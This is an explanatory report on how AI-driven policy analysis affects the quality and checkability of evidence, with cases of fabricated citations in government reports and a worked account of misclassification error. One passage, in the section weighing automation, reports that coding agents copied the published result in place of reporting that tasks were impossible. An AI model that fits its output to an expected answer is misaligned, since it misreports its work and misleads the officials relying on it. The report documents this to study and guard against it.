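# How automated policy analysis affects the quality and verifiability of policy evidence

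## What automated policy analysis is and what policy evidence has to do

Automated policy analysis is work that an AI system does, wholly or largely, to inform a policy decision. It covers searching for studies, coding documents (sorting them into categories), estimating a policy's effects, simulating outcomes, summarising, and drafting the reasons for a decision. Until a few years ago human analysts did nearly all of this work, and in most governments they still do most of it. The work produces policy evidence, which is the sources, data, analyses and summaries that someone offers to support a policy claim or decision.

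Policy evidence has to support the claims that ministers or officials draw from it. It also has to let other people, such as a parliamentary committee, a court or a sceptical parent, check whether those claims are right. Automating the analysis can change how well evidence meets one of these requirements without changing how well it meets the other.

### Some terms from AI

Most automated policy analysis systems are built on a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, explains that these models learn from examples, and that the training procedure adjusts the strengths of their internal connections whenever the output is wrong. Nobody enters the facts by hand. The prompt is the text a user gives the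 model, including instructions and any pasted documents. Changing the wording of the prompt can change the answer, so anyone who wants to repeat an automated analysis needs the exact prompt and the exact model.

Hallucination is output that reads well but has no basis in fact or in the documents supplied, such as a statistic that no one measured. Retrieval is a partial remedy in which software searches a document store for passages relevant to the question, then adds them to the prompt so that the model can draw its answer from them. *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials* (Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues, 2025), a working paper of the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, describes one such tool, Fragments. The inspectorate of the French finance ministry built it on all its own reports since 2006 and those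 of the national audit court. Even with retrieval, a model can misstate a passage in its prompt.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, writing and running code or using other tools. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so "with little to no human oversight".

### From a question to a minister's claim

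Suppose an education minister asks whether banning phones in schools raises test scores. An analyst would begin by finding the existing research. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, call this literature small and mixed. Earlier researchers found higher scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, no academic effect in Sweden, and better grades for girls in Norwegian middle schools.

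Software has helped with this kind of search for over a decade, mainly by screening titles and abstracts. Newer "deep research" tools split a question into smaller ones, answer them in turn and write up a review. The OECD suggests that researchers who used to write a few reviews from scratch could instead check and build on dozens of machine-made ones. Models can also help to grade the studies. In a 2025 test that Jacobzone and colleagues cite, ChatGPT agreed with a human assessor on 16 of the 19 items in a checklist for the trustworthiness of randomised trials. If the search misses the Swedish study, however, the minister gets a rosier picture, and a reader of the finished review cannot easily see that anything is missing.

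The analyst next needs data on which schools restricted phones, when, and how their pupils did afterwards. Allcott and colleagues took adoption dates from the sales records of Yondr, the largest American supplier of lockable phone pouches, and linked them to test scores, administrative records, surveys and GPS signals from devices on school grounds. A ministry without such records might have to collect thousands of school policies and code them. Models can do this in bulk. Norway's audit office, for example, used machine learning and text mining to analyse more than 300,000 police cases, according to the OECD's *Policy evaluation* page. But coding involves judgement. A "no-show" rule lets pupils keep a silent phone out of sight, while a pouch locks it away until the end of the day. Coding both as "ban" partly determines the result before any estimation, because the analyst can no longer estimate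 their effects separately.

Then comes the analysis. Allcott and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design, which in its simplest form is

effect = (change in scores at schools that adopt pouches) − (change over the same period at similar schools that do not).

If average scores rise by 2 points at the adopting schools and by 1.5 points at the others, the estimated effect is half a point. That estimate is sound only if scores in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the pouches, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers checked that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand. They found an average effect close to zero over three years and could rule out gains above roughly 0.008 standard deviations. High schools gained about 0.024 standard deviations, or 0.9 of a percentile point, while middle schools lost about half as much. Any such number is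 the product of an analysis path, the full series of choices (sample, variables, model, test) that leads from a dataset to one reported result.

Agents can now do much of this step. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data and code behind 54 published papers and 221 tasks, nearly all of which were to reproduce a published result. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right and every task right for 78.0% of the papers. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 62.1% and 35.8% on the same measures. These scores measure the agents' ability rather than how reproducible social science is, because the researchers had kept only results that came out identically in three manual runs, plus ten tasks that were impossible for lack of data or code.

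*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) gave agents a harder task. They received the data and the description of methods for 48 papers but had to write the analysis code themselves. Leading models were "quite successful", though GPT-5.4 did better in one agent program than in two others. Some systems automate more of the process. *HLER* (2026) describes the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project in Zurich as running from the choice of question to the finished paper.

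The last step turns results into a sentence that a minister can say, and it tends to drop qualifications. *School Cell Phone Bans and Student Achievement*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a study of one large Florida school district by the economists David Figlio and Umut Özek. It reports that two years after a ban, scores were "significantly higher than before". In research writing, "significantly" usually means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but a minister may take it to mean "a lot". The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, put the average gain at less than one percentile point, based on a draft that had not been peer reviewed. A language model or a tired official asked for a one-line briefing could easily produce "phone bans raise test scores". That line omits the single district, the two-year wait, the size of the gain and the Swedish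 result. In an automated chain, each step can pass its output to the next without anyone reading it.

### True but uncheckable, false but checkable

Evidence quality is how well evidence supports the claim drawn from it. It includes faithfulness to sources, accurate measurement, sound inference and robustness. Verifiability is whether someone other than the producer can check, with reasonable effort, if a claim is right. The two often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

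Suppose the ministry runs an excellent study on confidential pupil records, but nobody keeps the code an agent wrote for it, and the vendor later withdraws the model. The minister truthfully announces that scores in upper secondary schools rose by just under one percentile point, but no outsider can tell this from an invented result. Real analysts work under some of the same constraints. The French inspectorate's data team has access to confidential administrative data, which Jacobzone and colleagues say makes possible robust evaluations that could not otherwise be done. But relying on confidential data also means that fewer people can check the work. Allcott and colleagues, who relied on records from the company Yondr, published their analysis plan in advance, so outsiders can check whether they reported the outcomes they said they would, even without access to those records.

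Suppose the minister says the American pouch study found higher scores in schools of every kind. The claim is false and worthless as evidence, but anyone can check it in a minute, because the abstract of the paper by Allcott and colleagues is public and reports an average effect close to zero. A journalist can correct the claim the same afternoon, so it may do less damage to public debate than a subtler error in a closed dataset.

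The effort needed to check evidence matters more once machines do the writing. Suppose an agent produces a review with 200 citations in 15 minutes, and a careful reader needs ten minutes to check each one. A full check would take more than 33 hours, so hardly anyone will do it, even though every citation is open to inspection. But automation can also make checking easier. An agent that stores every script and discarded attempt leaves a better record than an analyst who worked in a spreadsheet and has since left. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes the central question for its field as whether an agent's search through possible analyses "can be made transparent and auditable".

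### Four ways to check a claim

A source check establishes whether the cited work exists and contains what the claim attributes to it. This requires only the source and some time. The check tests faithfulness, the agreement between a claim and its source, but cannot show that the source itself is right.

Computational reproduction means obtaining the reported numbers again from the same data and code. It exposes typing errors, missing files and results that nobody can regenerate, but it repeats mistakes in the code. If an analyst has entered the wrong adoption year for a hundred schools, the rerun gives the same wrong estimate.

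Robustness is the degree to which a result holds when the same data are analyzed in other defensible ways. For instance, Allcott and colleagues repeated their analysis using only comparison schools that reported no recent change in phone policy. Their main results held but were less precise. To test robustness, a checker needs the data and enough knowledge of schools to judge which alternatives are defensible.

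Replication tests the same claim on new data, and its results are often the hardest to interpret. Figlio and Özek found a gain in Florida of about 0.6 of a percentile point overall, while the national study found an average near zero. But the Florida district had a no-show rule and the national study concerned pouches. The results may conflict, or both may be correct because the studies examined different policies.

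A claim can pass any one of these checks and still fail another. Each check is more useful when someone independent of the claim's producer does it.

### How far governments use these tools

Official sources give a limited picture of how governments use AI in policy evaluation. The OECD collected 200 examples of AI in government across 11 functions for a September 2025 report, and only five concerned policy evaluation, the fewest of any function. The examples are not a random sample, and the OECD cautions against generalising from them in *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, partly because governments may report some kinds of project more readily than others. The OECD's page on policy evaluation describes most applications as "still in the experimental stage".

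A newer survey, in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), covers 36 member countries, but not Germany or the United States. It counts a country as a user if its government reports any use in the area.

| Use of AI in government | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Internal processes | 31 (86%) |
| Public services | 27 (75%) |
| Policymaking | 13 (36%) |
| Generative AI for reports or summaries that inform decisions | 15 (42%) |
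| Generative AI to help draft policy documents | 13 (36%) |

The share of countries reporting policymaking has barely changed since the previous round, when it was 11 of 33. However, the data stop at the end of 2024, before either model that Alizadeh and colleagues tested was released.

Surveys of individual officials suggest wider use. ITIF's *Over 70% of public servants worldwide use AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, which the polling firm Public First conducted for the Center for Data Innovation. More than 70% use AI, and only 18% think that governments use it effectively. Google sponsored the survey, which covers every kind of task. On policy work specifically, public servants told researchers at ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, that they used generative AI to draft policy briefs, build econometric models and analyse submissions.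 In New Zealand, the Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* found 545 uses in 59 organisations, 167 of them operational, with policy work among the common areas. Most likely, formal projects in policy analysis remain few while informal use by individual officials is common. If so, official inventories leave out much of AI's contribution to policy evidence.

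### The case for automation and the case for concern

Supporters of automated policy analysis point out that governments do little evaluation. Jacobzone and colleagues report that rigorous impact evaluations remain underused because money, skills and political demand are lacking, and because officials assume that their programmes already work. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions spends 0.24% of its budget on research, evaluation and analytics. Evaluations also often arrive after the decision they should have informed, and faster analysis could inform a policy while officials can still change it. Automated analysis can also cover more material. The number of evaluations of climate policies has roughly quadrupled in a decade and is now more than a small team can read, and the OECD has used AI to assess more than 1,500 environmental policies in 41 countries.

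Some policies go without an impact evaluation because they apply to everyone, which leaves no comparison group. A phone ban in every school in the country would have this problem. Britain's carbon tax had it too, because it applied to all fossil-fired power plants, so researchers used machine learning to predict what the plants would have done without the tax. Such a prediction makes an estimate possible, but it assumes that the patterns in past data would have continued.

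Automated policy analysis could produce errors faster than people can catch them. Official reports have already cited works that do not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that current techniques cannot reduce failure rates to the level that many high-stakes settings require. It also points to early evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In an experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, two agents, Claude Code and Codex, were given ten impossible tasks and correctly reported every time that they were impossible. When the researchers added the published paper to the files, accuracy on those tasks fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90.0% for Codex, because the agents tended to take the expected number from the paper. Ten tasks is a small sample, but an agent that copies the result it is supposed to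 test cannot verify it. The researchers could also steer the agents towards analyses that matched the published results by making subtle changes to the prompt.

Human evaluators can be biased too. Jacobzone and colleagues note that those inside the agency that runs a programme may lean towards preserving it. The dispute over automated analysis is largely about what to compare it with. Relying on a quick automated estimate with a hidden flaw looks reckless if the alternative is a careful human study, but it may look like progress if nobody would otherwise have evaluated the policy. Even then, a wrong number published by a ministry could do more harm than admitting that there is no estimate. Governments have collected little evidence that would help settle the dispute. Only 10 of the 36 countries in the OECD's 2026 survey report measuring any effect of their AI projects, financial or otherwise.

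## Whether a claim matches the source it cites

A citation can fail the test of faithfulness, or agreement between claim and source, in four ways, listed here from the easiest to detect to the hardest:

- The cited work does not exist. This is a fabricated citation.
- The work exists, but the reference gives a wrong title, date or link.
- The reference is right, but the work does not support the claim.
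- The work supports a narrower claim, and the writer has dropped a qualification.

A librarian can catch invented works and wrong details from the reference list alone. But someone has to compare a claim with its source to see whether the source supports it or whether the claim leaves out a qualification, and that often takes knowledge of the subject.

### Works that do not exist

A language model writes references as it writes any other text, by predicting what comes next. Because references follow a strict pattern, a model without a database to consult can still produce a surname from the right field, a title that fits the claim, a suitable journal and believable page numbers. The parts fit together plausibly, but the model has not looked the paper up.

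South Africa's communications department published a draft national AI policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. Later that month the news outlet News24 reported that some of the academic work in the draft's reference list was fictitious. After hearing about an invented journal in the list, Tyronne McCrindle of the civil rights group Article One checked it and identified six sources that seemed fabricated, he writes in *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*. The list had 67 entries, according to iAfrica, so these six made up about 9% of it. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. His statement, as reported by TechCentral, called unverified AI-generated citations the "most plausible explanation", which is an inference about what his drafters did. A gazette notice formalised the withdrawal on 12 June, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft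 AI policy officially retracted* (2026). *We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the new draft has been delayed to March 2027.

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consultancy Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a 526-page health staffing plan, published in May 2025. At least four of the works it cites do not exist or appear not to, according to *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* in The Independent, a local news outlet. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as a co-author of a cited study on the cost-effectiveness of retaining rural nurses, told the outlet that her team had never done such an analysis and had never had the financial data for one. Another reference linked to an unrelated article in a respiratory therapy journal. The journal's owner later confirmed that it had never published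 the cited work, and Deloitte said it had used AI "to support a small number of research citations" but not to write the report, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

The May 2025 "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, from a US commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., cites 522 studies, according to *RFK Jr.’s ‘MAHA report’ revealed to have cited studies that don’t exist* (Freedman, 2025). Seven of them (1.3%) do not appear to exist, according to *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* by NOTUS, a nonprofit news outlet. Its reporters spent five days checking the citations, according to Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.’s ‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Fake Studies*. They searched for titles, looked through the contents of journals and wrote to the listed authors. The epidemiologist Katherine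 Keyes told them that she had done research on the topic but had not written the paper listed under her name. The administration called the problems formatting issues. The Washington Post found a marker in some of the links that often indicates ChatGPT, according to iAfrica, so AI involvement is likely, but the government has not confirmed it.

### Real works with wrong references

A model that has learned only fragments of a real reference, such as the author and the journal, may fill the gaps with likely words. Deloitte's report for the Australian government contained errors of this kind. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had hired the firm in December 2024 to review the computer system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte had used generative AI for "completing and formatting citations" and for summarising a legal case, according to letters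 released under freedom-of-information law (DEWR, 2025). The firm confirmed that the tools had probably contributed to the errors.

One footnote cited the legal scholar Terry Carney and gave a journal in which he had published, with the correct year and volume, but the wrong title for his article. The footnotes also cited invented works, including two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who had published blog posts with similar titles. Deloitte cited one of the books on five pages. A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist, whose enquiry reached DEWR on 22 August 2025. In an apology that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed the appropriate review processes.

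The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published two reports with false references in October and November 2025. Researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, found some passages unconvincing and clicked on the links. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes (5.3%) were wrong, according to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which cites the magazine Der Spiegel. That count includes every incorrect footnote, so it is not directly comparable with the counts of invented works elsewhere.

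A dead link proves little by itself, because organisations reorganise their websites. The wording of one link cited by ENISA was better evidence that a model had invented it. The link supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group and contained the name APT29, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A model composing a likely address would easily make this mistake, but a person copying a real one would not. ENISA spoke of human errors and said that AI had made "minor editorial revisions".

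### Real works that do not support the claim

A model asked for a source to support a sentence tends to give one on the same topic, because the sentence and the source's title share much of their vocabulary. But a source on the right topic may not have tested the claim, or may have found the opposite. The risk of a mismatch is greatest when the writer has already settled on the claim and only wants a citation for it.

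Even with its title corrected, the citation of Carney's article does not match the claim it is meant to support. Deloitte cited the article to justify a modular design for the penalty system, but the academic who complained pointed out that Carney argues against excessive conditions on welfare. CFO Dive, citing the Associated Press, reports that the firm also attributed an invented quotation to a Federal Court judgment. The judgment was real, so checking only that each source exists would not have caught the invented quotation.

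NOTUS found similar problems among the real studies in the American report. The commission cited a review as showing that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric drugs for children. The review compared antidepressants with each other and with a placebo, and one of its statisticians, Joanne McKenzie, told NOTUS that it did not include psychotherapy. The commission also cited a study on screen time and children's sleep, but its author said that her participants had been college students. Nobody has established whether a model or a person misread these papers.

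### Claims that lose a qualification

A model asked for a one-line summary may drop qualifications such as "in one district" or "among adults", because it is trained to produce fluent text and a sentence usually reads just as well without them. The resulting claim is still close to the source, so a hurried reader who opens the source may see matching numbers and miss the omission.

The American report cited an invented paper for a claim about overprescribing for childhood asthma. The paper's supposed first author, Harold Farber, has done similar research, which the commission could have cited instead. Farber told NOTUS that the claim would still overgeneralise, because his data came from one Medicaid managed care programme in Texas between 2011 and 2015. With a real paper in the footnote, a search engine would no longer have exposed the error, and only a careful reader would have noticed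 that the claim went beyond the data.

The corrected *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025) appears to contain another example. Its chapter on AI cites the security company KnowBe4 for the claim that over 80% of phishing emails identified in a six-month period reportedly used AI "to some extent". Its executive summary says that AI-supported phishing accounts for more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide. The summary omits "to some extent" and extends the claim from phishing to social engineering, a wider category that also includes deception by telephone. Nothing suggests that a model wrote the summary. The change log for December 2025 and January 2026 lists only edits to references, and the two statements still disagree.

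### What retrieval removes and what it leaves

Retrieval, which adds passages from a document store to the prompt, should remove most fabricated citations. The program can copy each reference from a stored record instead of having the model write it, and can reject any reference without a record. Copying also makes wrong titles and dates rarer. Some fabricated citations will still get through if the model adds references from outside the store, or if a stored paper cites a work that does not exist, as some academic papers now do.

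Retrieval does much less to ensure that the source supports the claim. The search step commonly ranks passages by how similar they are to the question, but a passage can resemble the question without supporting the claim. The software also divides documents into short chunks before searching them. *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (2026) compares two ways of doing this in a test on policy documents from the CDC, the American public health agency. With any method, a finding may land in one chunk and its limits in the next. If the search returns only the chunk with the finding, the model cannot report the limits.

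Models can misrepresent a source even when they are given the whole text. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on tasks that included writing policy briefs from scientific papers. For comparison, it used 85 papers whose authors had also published a brief. In examples that experts reviewed, models left out quantitative findings and methods, and invented numbers and causal statements. The examples show that such errors occur, but not how often.

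Models check claims more accurately when someone has selected the evidence for them. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that average accuracy rose by 233% when models were given summaries of articles by the fact-checker PolitiFact. The best system reached a macro F1 score of 0.90. (Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged over the categories, and a perfect score is 1.) But a PolitiFact article already contains a human verdict on the claim, whereas a policy analyst usually has only the original study and has to work out the verdict from it.

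RAND, an American research institute, built a test closer to that work. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) assembled claims that a reader could compare with published policy reports. They first tried to generate the claims automatically, but the systems had difficulty writing good complex claims, so people had to substantially revise the AI's drafts. The systems under test then judged how truthful each claim was against its source.

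The researchers used six categories of truthfulness instead of just true and false, so they could see how systems handled unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. For example, a report might claim that phone bans raise test scores and cite a study of one Florida district. The study did find a gain, but the claim omits that it came from a single district and took two years to appear. With six categories, such a claim can be rated somewhere between true and false.

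Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 54%. Random guessing would score about 17% if the six categories were equally common, so by that measure the systems did much better than chance, but they still put roughly half the claims in the wrong category. Pascal's newsletter post *The Mirage of Grounded AI* reports that accuracy rose to 75–80% when the task was only to say true or false. It lists the systems as standard retrieval, GraphRAG (retrieval that uses a map of how items in the documents are connected) and a model with a long prompt. ChatGPT wrote the post, so RAND's full report would be a safer source for the true-or-false score. If the 75–80% figure is right, a ministry that used such a system to screen 200 citations would get 40 to 50 wrong verdicts.

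RAND calls these results preliminary and recommends testing newer reasoning models and other retrieval methods. Its figures are for baseline systems from April 2026 or earlier, and the *Sci2Pol* results are older. Neither benchmark covers the models a ministry would buy in October 2026, which may well do better.

### People misquote sources too

Human writers often make the errors that are harder to detect. Jergas and Baethge, in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), pooled 28 studies in which reviewers compared statements in medical papers with their cited sources. They estimated that 25.4% of the statements contained an error and 11.9% contained a major one, such as citing a source that does not support the claim. Their 2025 update put the rates at 16.9% and about 8%. Most of the papers behind these estimates appeared before language models were in common use.

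At the lower rate of 8%, a report with 522 citations would contain about 42 major errors even if people had written all of it. Seven invented works embarrassed the American government. The comparison is rough because medical journals and government reports are different kinds of writing, but it suggests that public scandals reflect the easiest errors to find more than the most common ones.

Press coverage of the Australian case contains a likely example of ordinary misquotation. iAfrica writes that Deloitte refunded $290,000 of a $440,000 fee, and The Independent also gives the refund as US$290,000. But DEWR's letter asks for the final instalment of A$97,587.11, including sales tax, which is about 22% of the contract. According to a Greens press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Finance Department gave the same amount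 to a Senate hearing. A DEWR spokesperson also confirmed to CFO Dive that the firm had repaid over A$97,000. The wrong figure is probably the value of the whole contract in US dollars, which Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) gives as US$290,000.

The objection that people misquote too is largely right about unsupported claims and lost qualifications. It is unclear whether models make these errors more or less often than people, because the medical studies measured errors in writing while RAND measured errors in checking. The objection is weaker for fabricated citations. A reader can open a misquoted paper and find the mistake. If the reference is invented, the reader has to prove that the paper does not exist, and to do this the NOTUS reporters had to run searches and write to authors. A detailed reference also used to be fair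 evidence that the writer had at least seen the work, but it is weaker evidence now that a model can produce one in a second.

### A false footnote under a sound finding

The organisations responsible mostly replied that their findings stood. Deloitte said this about both of its reports, and the American health department said that the substance of its report "remains the same" after removing the seven invented sources. ENISA's change log records no change to any conclusion. The reply is sound as far as it goes, since an invented source does not make a true claim false, but the claim's credibility then depends on its other support.

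In Australia, Deloitte's central finding, that it could not assure the government that the penalty system complied with the law, had support besides the report's citations. The firm had examined the system's code for the review, and that work did not depend on whether Burton Crawford had written a particular book. According to the Greens, the Commonwealth Ombudsman also found that the system had unlawfully cancelled the payments of more than 1,000 people over two years. A critic quoted in a press report that RealKM (2025) reproduces argued that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis. DEWR had agreed to the use of an AI tool on the code, and correcting the footnotes does not show whether that part of the analysis was right.

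The Canadian plan is harder to defend in this way. Deloitte cited the invented study of rural nurses for the claim that recruitment incentives bring "inherent cost savings". A government deciding how much to spend on such incentives needs to know whether this is true. An error count treats this citation the same as another invented one, which Deloitte used for the statement that the pandemic increased the workload of respiratory therapists. That statement is very probably true, and few readers would dispute it.

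Chris Bruce, a resident of the province, complained to its accounting regulator, which then opened an investigation. He told The Independent that he objected to using AI to supply citations at all, because a researcher should review the literature first and draw conclusions from it (*Accounting watchdog to investigate Deloitte over fake citations in $1.6M healthcare report*). His objection also bears on the firm's defence. If removing the citations does not change the conclusions, the conclusions did not rest on them, and a reader who thought they did was misled.

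Unlike the others, Malatsi withdrew the draft. In a statement carried by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the false references were "not a mere technical issue" because they had compromised the credibility of the whole draft. Yet nobody had shown that its proposals were wrong. According to Mondaq's *The Hallucinatory Irony Of It All*, the next version will probably take much the same direction, since both build on a 2024 policy framework. The withdrawal delayed the policy by most of a year, but it also avoided asking the public to comment on proposals whose evidence they could not check.

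A claim that corrections leave the findings unchanged also needs checking. Deloitte gave DEWR this assurance after a review that it called independent but that its own chief risk officer had directed.

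## How errors in machine reading and coding reach a conclusion

A reader who doubts a citation can open the source. A claim such as "one in seven evaluations reports failure" is harder to check because it summarises thousands of documents, and if a model coded them, probably nobody has read most of them. The model's mistakes are then included in the percentage a minister sees. How much they distort it depends on which mistakes the model makes and in which documents, and neither can be worked out from an overall accuracy figure.

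### How documents become data

Automated policy analysis usually has three steps. In screening, a model reads the title and abstract of each study found by a search, along with a description of the research question, and keeps or drops the study. In extraction, it reads the remaining documents and records the details researchers asked for, such as a policy's objective or the size of its effect. In classification, a model assigns each extract to a category, such as "effective" or "ineffective", that software can count. Officials sort responses to public consultations in much the same way. Each step uses only the previous step's output, so classification cannot recover a finding that extraction missed.

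The Stockholm Environment Institute, a research organisation, has done the last two steps on a large scale. Dzebo and Kappe (2026), in *Classifying and benchmarking LLM-extracted summaries for policy evaluation*, describe a database built from 2,164 documents (1,533 audits and 631 policy evaluations) covering 116 countries. The institute's AI Reader, which uses language models, extracted 81,758 short summaries from them. Smaller programs, trained on summaries that people had labelled, then sorted each summary into a class. A formula turned the classes into a score from 0 to 100 for each document. A summary classed as "effective" is worth 90 points, "partially effective" 60 and "not effective" 10.

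The institute puts the AI Reader's agreement with human coding at about 85%, based on a pilot with four documents that Kappe and Dzebo (2025) report in *Can AI produce reliable and consistent data analysis?* The researchers analysed each document by hand and ran the tool on it about ten times, rewording their questions and instructions to bring its answers closer to their own. They then averaged the agreement scores. Because they used the same four documents to tune and test the tool, the result probably overstates its agreement with human coding. The researchers also disagreed among themselves on some answers, so a perfect score was impossible. The tool's answers were between 69% and 90% consistent across repeated runs. The researchers saw no invented facts, probably because they had told the tool to give page references and direct quotations.

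The classifying programs were tested more strictly, on summaries from documents not used in training. Their accuracy ranged from 78.6% to 90.1% across nine variables, with a mean just under 85%. (The text of the 2026 brief gives the mean as 90%, which does not match its table.) The lowest score was for effectiveness, probably the variable a minister cares about most. That score is based on 84 summaries, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 69% to 86%. As a rough guide, if extraction and classification are each right 85% of the time and their errors are unrelated, about 72% of the final codes are right.

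### How 5% becomes 14%

Suppose a ministry has 10,000 policy evaluations, 5% of which report that the policy failed. A model codes each evaluation as "failure" or "other". It correctly codes 90% of the evaluations that report failure (its sensitivity) and 90% of the rest (its specificity).

| | Model codes "failure" | Model codes "other" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation reports failure | 450 | 50 | 500 |
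| Evaluation does not | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

The model is right about 90% of the documents, yet it reports a failure rate of 14%, nearly three times the true one. About two-thirds of the evaluations it flags do not report failure. The other evaluations outnumber the failures by 19 to 1, so a 10% error rate among them produces more false flags than there are failures to find. In general,

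observed rate = (true rate × sensitivity) + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

and here 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14.

Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase the reported rate to 14.5%, further from the truth. Raising specificity to 99% would lower it to about 5.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of online content moderation, likewise finds that false positives cause most of the error when a category is rare. A ministry that wants to count rare failures should therefore ask about specificity first.

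If the ministry knows both error rates, it can rearrange the formula:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to language models that grade answers.

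To learn the error rates, the ministry needs people to code a random sample of the same documents, preferably without seeing the model's codes. A sample of 400 would contain about 20 failures. If the model flagged 18 of those and 38 of the other 380, its estimated sensitivity and specificity would both be 90% and the correction would return 5%. But these estimates are uncertain. Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 3.8 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 9%.

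The sample has to be random because the documents that are easiest to obtain may also be the easiest to code. If the model makes fewer mistakes on them, the ministry will underestimate the model's error rates and correct for them too little.

### When the correction goes wrong

The formula assumes that the model makes mistakes at the same rate wherever the ministry applies it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this assumption. The study used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, estimated the model's error rates from 164 hand-checked pairs, and applied the correction to a set of 65,704 pairs.

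Now suppose the ministry wants to compare audits with other evaluations, and half of its documents are audits. Both groups have a true failure rate of 5%, and the model's sensitivity is 90% in both. But auditors write critically even about policies that worked, so specificity is 85% for audits and 95% for the rest. The measured failure rates are then 18.75% for audits and 9.25% for the rest. The ministry corrects both using the average specificity of 90% and gets about 11% for audits and slightly below zero for the rest. Its overall estimate is still right, at 5%, but the correction has widened the false gap between the groups from 9.5 to about 12 percentage points.

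Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used simulations and real exam-style questions to study this problem in a different setting, where one model marks the answers of two others. When the marker accepted wrong answers from one model more often than from the other, applying the same correction to both could be worse than applying none. On biology questions, the shared correction produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring error rates separately for each group. For the ministry, this means hand-coding enough of both the audits and the other evaluations, which costs more.

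*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) found that when ChatGPT and Llama 2 coded interviews with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, their errors varied with the characteristics of the people interviewed. An analyst comparing groups of refugees could have mistaken these errors for real differences between the groups. Those models are now old, but a ministry can find out whether a newer one has the same fault only by checking its errors group by group.

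The correction is also useless when a model misses nearly everything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a model that checked the work of automated transaction agents and caught about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one set of cases the model flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true rate from its count.

### How the choice of model and prompt changes the result

An analyst has to choose a model and word a prompt before coding anything, and several choices are usually defensible. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) note that many policymakers and analysts already use commercial models to interpret and score AI legislation, although outputs vary across prompts and models.

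Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices change a statistical conclusion. They took 37 coding tasks from 21 social science datasets that already had human labels. Eighteen models labelled the texts, each with at least five prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, first with the human labels and then with the models' labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

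The researchers counted three kinds of wrong conclusion. A false positive is a statistically significant difference that appears only with the machine labels, and a missed effect is one that appears only with the human labels. A reversed effect is significant with both sets of labels but in opposite directions. The overall risk is the average of the error rate for hypotheses with no true difference and the error rate for those with one.

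| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
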